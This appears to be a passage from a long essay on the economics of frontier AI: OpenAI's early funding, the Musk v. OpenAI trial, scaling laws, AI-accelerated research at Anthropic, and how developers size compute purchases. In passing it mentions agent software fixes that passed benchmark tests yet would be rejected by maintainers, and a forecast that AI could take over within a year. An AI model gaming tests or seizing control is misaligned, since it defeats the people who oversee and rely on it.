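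The ceiling turned out to be too low. Tenfold gains every year for four or five years would have made hardware 10,000 to 100,000 times faster, and chips improved far less than that. OpenAI's compute bill for 2025 was well above $10 billion, although only about half of it paid for research. Sutskever also expected robotics to be "completely solved" by 2020, and he thought the most promising route to AGI was to have programs compete against each other in games. OpenAI's most capable systems instead developed from models trained on text. But he was right, and early, in predicting that spending would rise.

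After the Dota program beat leading professionals in one-on-one games in August 2017, Musk wrote that it was time for OpenAI to take its next step. The founders discussed setting up a company that could take money from investors. Shivon Zilis, a go-between, told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to raise much more than $100 million at the start, because the data centre they needed would cost that much alone. She suggested that a first round of $200 million to $1 billion would satisfy them.

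The talks broke down over control. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, the right to appoint the largest group of directors, and to be chief executive. Brockman and Sutskever told him they feared creating a structure that could give one person absolute power over AGI. Musk had already held back his quarterly donation of $5 million, and in September he wrote that he would give nothing more until they committed to staying. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs in the meantime.

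Afterwards they all agreed that OpenAI would remain a charity for the time being. According to Zilis's September message, Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. Altman was sure only of tens of millions, though he mentioned that Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropic funder, might give about $100 million if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Even the higher amount would have paid for only the data centre and perhaps a few years of salaries, not the exponential growth in hardware that Sutskever had asked for.

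### Keeping up with Google

By January 2018 the founders were considering selling digital tokens to the public. Musk refused to support the sale, saying it would destroy OpenAI's credibility, and warned that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He forwarded the discussion to Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI whom he had hired away to Tesla the year before.

Karpathy's reply is the clearest explanation in the emails of why AGI had become so expensive. He wrote that DeepMind's operating expenses had been about $250 million in 2016, excluding compute, and might since have risen to half a billion a year. Alphabet, with profits of around $20 billion, could easily afford that. He strongly suspected that compute was necessary for AGI and might even be sufficient, because progress had come mainly from bigger systems and more data, while the core algorithms had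 changed little since the 1990s.

Karpathy also thought that a clever idea gave a laboratory little lasting advantage. Once a laboratory published an advance, any rival could build it into its own systems almost at once, and the rival with the most compute would gain the most. OpenAI was publishing most of its work, so it might even be helping Google for free. If he was right, a small laboratory with excellent researchers could make discoveries and still fall further behind.

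He doubted that turning OpenAI into an ordinary company would solve this. The change would probably attract a lot of investment, but building a product would take attention away from research, the company might never catch up, and investors might push it in the wrong direction. He recommended attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would be its "cash cow". OpenAI would help Tesla finish a self-driving car within two or three years, and sales of the cars would then pay for AI research. Musk agreed entirely. In *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, OpenAI (2024) recalled that the plan would have given it a budget of a billion dollars immediately, growing exponentially after that, but that its staff did not want to work for Tesla.

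Both men worked for Tesla and stood to gain from the merger. Karpathy wrote that he saw no other way to reach Google's scale within a decade, and that tying OpenAI to another large company, such as Apple or Amazon, would fail because the cultures were incompatible. OpenAI found the money elsewhere in about eight years. In March 2026, it closed a $122 billion funding round, including $50 billion from Amazon, according to Tom's Hardware.

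Brockman was more hopeful at the time. He told Musk that he and Sutskever could persuade reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that those people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. He still wanted OpenAI to try its best to remain a nonprofit, but he also wanted 900 employees by the end of 2020, custom chips and a massive data centre, which donors seemed unlikely to pay for.

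Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. That November he told Gabe Newell, the co-founder of the games company Valve, that he had lost confidence that OpenAI could muster the resources, and that Tesla had cash flow on the order of billions of dollars a year to build hardware. On 26 December he wrote to the founders that OpenAI had no chance of being relevant without a dramatic change in execution and resources, and that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." The same day he described their chances only in comparison with DeepMind and Google, and did not estimate what the work required.

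### From charity to capped-profit company

Altman spent 2018 designing a way to take investors' money without giving them everything AGI might earn. In March, Zilis reported that four or five large companies were interested in investing with returns capped at 50 times what they put in. By August Altman had a term sheet for a new partnership, OpenAI LP. The term sheet included a warning that investors might lose everything and should view their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's wealth, read it and called it a plain for-profit structure. He thought it would be hard to argue that investors wouldn't care about their returns.

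OpenAI announced the partnership in March 2019. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their stake, and anything beyond that would belong to the original charity. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds. The charity's board controlled the partnership. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the charity's mission.

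In the draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk, the founders wrote that they had needed to grow much faster than planned because compute investments in the field were rising exponentially. They expected to raise "many billions of dollars" for cloud computing, supercomputers and staff, and said they hadn't been able to raise that much as a charity. Hoffman and Khosla Ventures, Vinod Khosla's firm, led the first round. Khosla Ventures' investment was twice as large as its previous biggest initial bet, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

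The cap let OpenAI offer investors something between a gift and an ordinary share, and for some years this worked. Venture investments so rarely return 100 times the money put in that the cap probably put off few early investors. The cap mattered more as the company became valuable and needed far larger sums from investors who expected normal terms. In October 2025 OpenAI converted again, into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Investors now hold ordinary shares without a cap, and the charity owns a large stake.

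### The changed assumption

Goertzel assumed that the design for AGI already existed and that the remaining work was mostly programming, so his estimate depended mainly on how many people he would need and for how many years. Computers and the office would cost about $700,000 a year, or 14% of the budget. He thought a much larger budget would have sped up progress, but he had no use in mind for one a thousand times as large.

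By 2017 OpenAI's founders had a different method, in which a small team writes a fairly short program that lets a neural network learn from practice or data. The result depends heavily on the size of the network and how long it trains. The cost is the product of chips, time and the number of experiments. Unlike a programmer finishing a design, a team working this way can always train a larger network, so there is no obvious point at which to stop buying chips. The founders based this view on a few results, including Google's use of a hundred times the usual compute to improve an image classifier, and their own Dota program. The best-known scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its compute, data and size, came only in 2020.

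Competition also raised the estimates. Musk based his 2015 figure of $1 billion on what Google and Facebook were spending, and in 2018 he and Karpathy judged OpenAI's prospects by what Google could afford. If Google had been spending half as much, they would presumably have asked for less, even though AGI would have been just as hard to build. Competition raised salaries as well. "Billions a year" was therefore partly an estimate of what it would take to avoid losing to Google. A developer without rivals might have managed on less, or at least spent the money more slowly.

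OpenAI's later success is strong evidence that a method that uses a lot of compute can produce very capable systems, but weaker evidence that a cheap method is impossible. Nobody has built anything comparable with 33 programmers and ordinary computers, which counts against Goertzel's estimate, but the donors who turned him down in 2010 had not tested his estimate.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had taken his donations for a charity and then turned it into a business to enrich themselves. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. Musk wanted the court to remove both men and award the nonprofit $150 billion in damages, according to Reuters' *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonize Mars, OpenAI president testifies at trial* (2026).

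OpenAI's defence relied heavily on its need for capital. Brockman testified that Musk himself had wanted to change OpenAI's structure in 2017, because a nonprofit would find it too hard to raise the money that advanced AI required. He also testified that Musk wanted a majority stake partly to help him raise $80 billion for a city on Mars. In December 2016, Musk had told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been the wrong move, because DeepMind was moving very fast and OpenAI had less sense of urgency.

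Brockman also said that OpenAI had spent about $30 million on computing in 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). The $50 billion it expected to spend in 2026 was more than 1,600 times as much. The 2017 figure is puzzling, since OpenAI's revenue that year was about $33 million and it had 99 employees to pay. He may have been counting discounted compute at its full price. If the true figure was a third of what he said, the increase would be even larger. A source told Reuters in February 2026 that OpenAI was aiming to spend roughly $600 billion on compute through 2030 (*OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says*, 2026).

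Musk's lawyers, who had Brockman's private notes from 2017, argued that the founders also wanted to get rich. In one note, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. His stake was worth almost $30 billion by the time of the trial. In November 2017, two months after the founders had agreed to stay a charity, he wrote that he and Sutskever truly wanted a for-profit company, and that they couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit because if they converted three months later "it was a lie". PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* concluded from such passages that Musk had a point about being misled, but that the founders had a strong case for denying him control. The notes make it harder to believe that the founders changed the structure only because they needed compute, though they don't show that OpenAI could have stayed competitive on donations.

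The court never decided between these accounts. On 18 May, the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. The claim that Microsoft had aided a breach of charitable trust also failed because it depended on the claim against OpenAI, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Musk said he would appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact and substantial evidence supported its finding.

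## Does more money reliably produce more capable AI?

When OpenAI's founders decided in 2017 that they needed far more computers, they had only a few results to go on. Researchers have since measured how much a language model improves with more training compute. These scaling laws are the main reason to expect a better model from a bigger budget. But they measure something narrower than intelligence, and nobody has a comparable law for how far away AGI is.

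### The power law

A language model learns by predicting the next token, meaning a word or part of a word, in a very large collection of text. Its loss measures how far off the predictions are, and falls as the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models of many sizes. They found that loss fell smoothly as compute rose, following a power law:

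*L* = *k* × *C*<sup>−α</sup>

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute, *k* is a constant, and the exponent α sets how quickly the loss falls. Kaplan and colleagues put α at about 0.05. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.89, a cut of 11%. A hundred times the compute cuts it by 21%. To halve the loss, a developer needs 2<sup>1/0.05</sup> = 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times the compute. If the original training run cost $100 million, the new one would cost $100 trillion at the same prices, most of what the world economy produces in a year.

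So the returns diminish steeply, but developers can predict them. Some of the trends in the 2020 paper held over a range of more than ten million to one. A company can train a series of small models, draw a line through the results and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying for it. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), Ilya Sutskever, by then running his own company, said that businesses love scaling because it is a very low-risk way to invest, compared with telling researchers to come up with something.

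In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been dividing their compute badly. Their paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, introduced a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion, although training the two took about the same compute. DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on more than four times as much text. The paper also gave a fuller formula, in which *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens:

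*L* = 1.69 + 406/*N*<sup>0.34</sup> + 411/*D*<sup>0.28</sup>

The 1.69 is a floor that no amount of spending can lower, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.94, only 0.25 above the floor. If the formula is right, no amount of compute could halve that loss. The simpler power law works only while the loss is well above the floor.

### Why a small fall in loss can matter

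An 11% improvement in loss for ten times the money can be more valuable than it sounds, because loss is an average over tokens of very different difficulty. Almost any model can complete "the United States of", but few can supply the number after the equals sign in a long calculation. Once a model handles the easy tokens well, further reductions in loss have to come mostly from the difficult ones, where knowledge and reasoning help.

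Small gains in reliability also compound over long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a hundred-step job without a mistake about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will do so about 90% of the time. For a customer, cutting the error rate per step by less than one percentage point would turn a machine that usually fails into one that usually works.

A scaling law relates compute to average prediction error, though, and doesn't give those per-step rates. Researchers have no equally firm formula for predicting from that error whether a model can prove a theorem or manage a project. A funder can therefore estimate the next model's prediction error fairly well without knowing which jobs it will be able to do.

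### What money buys since 2024

The early scaling laws describe pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from text. Developers can't scale it up indefinitely, because the supply of text is limited. Since 2024 they have put much more of their compute into two other methods.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, perhaps taking thousands of steps, and a program grades the result. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. Sutskever told Patel that reinforcement learning can use a lot of compute, because each attempt is long and teaches the model relatively little. He had read on Twitter that companies were already using more compute for it than for pre-training.

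The other method is to use more compute at inference, when the model answers. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely used reasoning model, meaning one that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Spending more on a hard question can now improve the answer without new training. But the developer pays for that compute with every question, whereas it pays for a training run once.

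These methods raised the pace of improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. According to *METR time horizons*, a post from early 2026, that length was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

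The same post predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. A new method can improve very fast while it is cheap, but developers later have to weigh spending more on it against their other expenses. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises a developer's total compute bill by 9% if it starts at 1% of compute, but multiplies the bill by 5.5 if it starts at half.

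Spending more on inference also has limits. METR has proposed a way to find the point where an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, becomes more expensive than a person. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the study covered only agents working alone, whereas researchers usually use AI as a tool. A person who knows when to stop an unpromising attempt could get much more out of the same budget.

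### Altman's "Three Observations"

Sam Altman argued for continued spending in *Three Observations* (2025). He wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". By this rule, going from $1 billion to $10 billion adds as much intelligence as going from $100 million to $1 billion. Windows Central's *Sam Altman says AI prices will drop 10x yearly* reports his other two observations, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year and that the social and economic value of intelligence grows "super-exponentially" as intelligence rises linearly. Altman therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

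The conclusion depends on the claim about value, because the logarithm alone implies that each additional dollar buys investors less intelligence. Each additional unit of intelligence costs ten times as much as the one before. If each unit also makes the system ten times as valuable, value keeps pace with cost. If each unit only triples the value, value still grows exponentially, but after four units the cost has risen 10,000-fold and the value 81-fold. With super-exponential growth, the multiplier keeps rising, so value must eventually overtake cost, although a developer could run out of money before then.

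Altman had measurements to support a link between resources and performance. As compute increases, loss falls predictably and scores on many tests rise. But there is no agreed unit of intelligence, so whether intelligence rises with the logarithm of spending depends partly on the test used.

The fall in price is also documented, though the rate varies a good deal. Altman's example was a 150-fold drop in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. At a rate of tenfold a year, the drop over that period would have been only about twentyfold. A price also includes the seller's margin, so it can fall faster or slower than the cost.

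The claim that value will keep accelerating over the next several tenfold increases in spending is conjecture. A system that can do a whole job is plausibly worth far more than one that can do nine-tenths of it, since the employer still has to pay someone for the last tenth. But that doesn't show that the acceleration will continue, or that the value will turn into revenue.

### The case for doubt

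In a survey of 475 people, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies. The survey was conducted by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main scientific societies, which published the panel's report on the future of AI research in March 2025 (AAAI, 2025).

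The survey shows that doubt was the normal view among people who study AI. It is harder to use as a forecast, because respondents could interpret "current approaches" differently. Someone who took the phrase to mean pre-training could answer no and see later large gains from reinforcement learning as confirmation, while someone with a broader definition would count the same gains as evidence against the majority. Academics also rarely get to use the largest clusters, so they have less direct experience of what scale can do and some reason to hope that funders will pay for other things, while company researchers have the opposite bias.

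Sutskever had pressed for ever more hardware in 2017, but in his November 2025 interview he argued that the field was returning to research, "just with big computers", after an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He accepted that a hundred times more scale would make models different, but didn't believe it would transform everything.

His main reason was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. He and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever thought models were like the first student, only more so, because companies design their reinforcement learning partly with well-known tests in mind. That would explain why models scored well on difficult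 tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduced a second one and later brought back the first.

Sutskever also argued that important ideas don't need the largest computers. AlexNet, the 2012 program that set off the boom in neural networks, used two GPUs. The original experiments on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 each. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. This concession matters because a funder has to find out which of 50 promising ideas is the next transformer, and that may cost a great deal.

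Sutskever had a stake in the matter, as his company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion. Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI alone was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, and Sutskever replied that larger companies spread their research compute over many projects and products. But he granted that anyone trying to build the very best system would benefit from much more compute. The Decoder (2025) reports that he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing.

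### The doubts after 2026

The change in 2026 was easiest to see in mathematics. In May an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture about the unit distance problem, an 80-year-old geometry question. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven, with hardly any human help.

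AI also took on more of the work of building AI. OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (2026) says that in March the company's agents completed 23% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. By October they were completing 46%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to customers.

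The most closely studied case is Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one scale were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

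Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it. Still, these figures would be hard to reconcile with the kind of slowdown predicted at the start of the year. In a separate update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also found that the abilities models need for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

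All this makes the AAAI majority's view much harder to defend than it was in March 2025, even though nobody has yet built a system that meets OpenAI's Charter definition. It weakens Sutskever's position less, because he expected improvement to continue and questioned how far it would carry over to other kinds of work. Most of the 2026 evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest to grade and so the best suited to reinforcement learning. METR's *Notes* include a study in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the software fixes by recent agents that had passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests.

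A result from the ARC Prize bears directly on his argument. The prize grew out of François Chollet's work on measuring how efficiently a system learns, and it runs a test that a model has to figure out through trial and error. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026, up from 1.5% for its predecessor. Models may still learn far less efficiently than people, but the gap on this test narrowed sharply within one generation.

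### Separating money from better methods

Faster progress during a spending boom doesn't prove that the spending caused it, because researchers also find better methods that let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Chinchilla is a good example of this algorithmic progress. DeepMind trained it with about as much compute as Gopher and got a better model.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues tried to measure how much more compute and better methods had each contributed to progress. Using more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which makes training about 2.8 times more efficient each year. They also found that growth in compute had contributed more than better methods. Josh You's estimate of fourfold yearly growth in Anthropic's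 compute spending allows a rough illustration. If all of that spending went on training and methods were still improving at the older rate, the combined effect would equal an elevenfold yearly increase in compute, with spending responsible for somewhat more than half of the gain in logarithmic terms.

Spending and better methods can't be cleanly separated, because the search for better methods also costs money, for experiments and the people who design them. The disagreement over METR's report is mostly about this overlap. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

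Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replied that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments as well. He used an equation from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research compute)<sup>0.45</sup>

Labour here includes work done by AI. Under this equation, doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times as much labour if nothing else changes, but only twice as much if research compute also doubles. Tadepalli calculated that AI's share of the acceleration drops below half after allowing for a matching increase in compute.

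Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reads the same episode differently. He holds that progress went about twice as fast even though only the growth of labour had sped up, not the growth of compute. If so, a shortage of compute for experiments can't have been holding researchers back much. The two positions rest on different assumptions about how much extra compute Anthropic's researchers received, and only the company can supply the figures. It would help if developers published how they allocate compute, as Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes.

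Algorithmic progress lowers what a funder must spend to reach any given level of capability. At Ho's rate, training a model to today's standard two years from now would take about an eighth of the compute. The wish to be at the frontier keeps budgets rising, and much of the extra money goes toward getting there early. Better methods also spread to rivals, as Andrej Karpathy warned OpenAI's founders in 2018.

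### Forecasts and the price of research

The acceleration at Anthropic persuaded several forecasters to predict earlier dates. The AI Futures Project, known for its *AI 2027* scenario, tries to predict when a company would choose AI researchers with no humans over the world's best human team with no AI. Before METR's report, the group member with the earliest forecast gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think it will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

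They calculated from METR's figures that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. When they kept only the versions of their model that matched the new figure, the middle estimate was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. They could not establish why the model had been so inaccurate, which is a reason for caution about its new dates.

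Others moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also notes that many sceptics remain. Several of these forecasts draw on the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If Tadepalli is right about research compute, the AI Futures Project started from too high a figure.

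Automated research would also change what a budget buys. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. If agents can take over the rest of the job, a developer will be able to expand its research staff by renting more chips instead of recruiting scarce people. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster even without runaway acceleration. But the agents' experiments also need chips, and he still thinks it plausible that a shortage of compute for experiments will limit progress.

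## How do developers and their investors decide how much to commit?

A developer has to order computing power long before it knows how much its customers will want. Anthropic generally buys compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Set $602 Billion Revenue Test* (2026). Some of its long-term contracts are "take-or-pay", so it pays whether or not it uses the machines. If it orders too little, it has to turn customers away or take chips from its researchers, but if it orders too much, it may run out of money. Fast growth makes the problem worse, because a forecast that is off by a few months can be wrong by hundreds of billions of dollars.

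### Amodei's arithmetic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worked through the problem in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. At the start of 2026 its annualised revenue, which scales up recent sales to a full year, was about $10 billion. Its actual revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion.

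If Anthropic's annualized revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion by December 2026 and $1 trillion by December 2027. To be ready for that, Anthropic would have to order $1 trillion a year of compute in advance. Amodei assumed it would have to commit to five years, or $5 trillion in total.

| Growth from $10 billion | Revenue rate, end of 2026 | Revenue rate, end of 2027 | Yearly shortfall on $1 trillion of compute |
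|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $100 billion | $1 trillion | None |
| Fivefold a year | $50 billion | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold a year, starting a year late | $10 billion | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Amodei said that even revenue of $800 billion would bankrupt Anthropic, and that no hedge on earth could prevent it. That claim depends on his assumption that Anthropic would spend all its expected revenue on compute. A company that ordered only $500 billion of compute would survive on $800 billion of revenue. But it would still fail if revenue grew only fivefold, which would be exceptional growth in most industries, so his main point doesn't depend on the assumption.

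He concluded that Anthropic should buy enough to support revenue in the hundreds of billions and accept that it might not be able to serve everyone if demand grew faster. He also complained that some unnamed rivals seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet".

### Why not buy more if AGI is near?

Patel thought this caution fitted badly with Amodei's other forecasts. Amodei had a hunch that AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a year or two, and was 90% confident that it would within ten years. Employers pay around $50 trillion a year in wages. If a developer's AI will soon be able to do much of that work, Patel asked, why wouldn't the developer want the biggest data centre it could get?

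Amodei answered that he was confident about the technology but much less sure when the money would arrive. Even a brilliant new drug has to be tested, approved and manufactured, and a large company that wants to use AI has to get its lawyers and security staff to agree. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might come one or two years after AI amounting to a "country of geniuses", or conceivably five, which is too long for a developer with a trillion-dollar annual bill to wait.

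Patel replied that geniuses wouldn't have to wait for JPMorgan to hire them, because they could start their own companies or work on better AI. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year of compute would achieve much more than $300 billion, since returns to research diminish. Patel said it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei granted that there was some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. He added that nobody could sell him $10 trillion of compute for mid-2027 in any case, because it didn't exist.

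The disagreement is mostly about the delay between building AGI and getting paid for it. Amodei's caution is an expensive mistake if there is no delay, but a two-year delay would make it necessary even for someone who is certain that AGI is coming. Patel told him that his plans would suit someone who expected trillions in revenue in ten years. Amodei said that wasn't his view, and that he found it hard to see how the industry could fail to reach trillions before 2030.

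Amodei also pointed out that the industry as a whole was already building roughly what Patel wanted. He estimated that it would add 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and that this amount would roughly triple each year, to perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, that comes to $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. He was therefore arguing only that a single company shouldn't bet its survival on the exact year, not that the world should spend less on AI.

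### Profit as a forecasting error

Amodei thinks an AI developer makes a profit mainly when it has underestimated demand, whereas a young company normally loses money while it grows and becomes profitable later. In his example, which uses made-up round numbers, a developer pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half to train new models, which leaves a profit of $50 billion. If demand is lower than expected, the spare chips go to researchers, so the developer trains better models but makes less money or none. If demand is higher, profit rises and researchers get less compute.

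Patel asked why a developer that believed in AI progress would put only half of its compute into research. Amodei answered that returns to compute are logarithmic. Raising the research share from 50% to 70% would cost another $20 billion a year but make the research effort only 1.4 times as large, and the money might do more good spent on engineers or on serving customers.

Amodei argued that developers were losing so much because, although each model was profitable, they were spending far more on training the next one. A model that cost $1 billion to train might bring in $4 billion the next year and cost $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. In that same year, the company would be spending $10 billion on its successor. He expected the losses to end once training budgets stopped multiplying, and he thought three or four companies would then share the market and earn reasonable margins,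 as in cloud computing.

Patel objected that a developer that stopped training new models would keep its margins for perhaps two months. If so, the $2 billion isn't really profit, because the company has to spend it, and more, to stay in business. Investors who accept Amodei's accounting are trusting that the next model, at ten times the size, will also pay for itself.

### Pichai, Zuckerberg and the risk of spending too little

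Sam Altman sounded much less worried when he spoke to Stanford students in 2024. He said he didn't care, "I genuinely don't", whether OpenAI burned $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year, as long as it could find a way to pay the bills (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman doesn’t care how much AGI will cost*). Paying the bills was exactly what Amodei later worried about. Two years later, OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion a year on compute alone, although it would recover part of that from customers.

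Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that for Alphabet "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", as quoted in Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble*. He argued that if the company built too much, it would still own long-lasting infrastructure that it could use widely.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said much the same on the podcast *Access* in September 2025. He said misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but he thought building too slowly was the greater risk. If superintelligence was possible in three years and Meta had built for five, he said, it would be out of position for the most important technology in history. Amodei, by contrast, feared that AGI would arrive a year after the bills came due.

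There is a standard way to weigh these risks, which economists call the newsvendor problem. A newsvendor has to decide each morning how many papers to buy, and can't return the unsold ones. In Amodei's example, each dollar of compute used for customers supports three dollars of revenue. A dollar of compute too few loses $2 of profit, and a dollar too many wastes $1. A company that wants the highest average profit should keep buying until the chance that demand exceeds its capacity has fallen to

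*P*(demand > capacity) = cost / revenue = 1/3

So the company should buy more chips than its middle forecast calls for. Researchers can use the spare chips, so the waste is less than $1, which is a reason to buy even more. With margins like these, Pichai and Zuckerberg are right, as long as the company can survive its mistakes.

The formula leaves out bankruptcy. A company that fails loses all its future profits as well as the wasted dollar, and for Anthropic that risk outweighed the other considerations. Alphabet and Meta earn huge profits from advertising and can use surplus chips for their recommender systems. All three executives could therefore be right about their own companies. OpenAI is harder to fit into this explanation because it planned to spend on Alphabet's scale without Alphabet's profits. Amodei was presumably thinking of OpenAI when he told Fortune in 2025 that announcements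 of such plans were "kind of frothy" and that a business should care about "bringing in cash, not setting cash on fire".

### How Anthropic's forecast turned out

By the end of October 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year, according to EconoTimes. This was already far above the $50 billion that fivefold growth would have produced by December, and not far short of the $100 billion from tenfold growth. Amodei had guessed in February that growth would slow a little during the year, so demand was near the top of the range he thought likely.

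Anthropic hadn't bought enough compute. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue for July to September was $17 billion, up 47% from the previous quarter. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Anthropic mainly blamed compute bought under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. It also booked $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. Without them, it would have made an operating profit. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, the operating margin fell from 19% to 15%.

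Customers noticed the shortage too. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, cited by the technology analyst Nick Patience, 62% of companies using Anthropic's Claude said usage limits or lack of capacity had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini.

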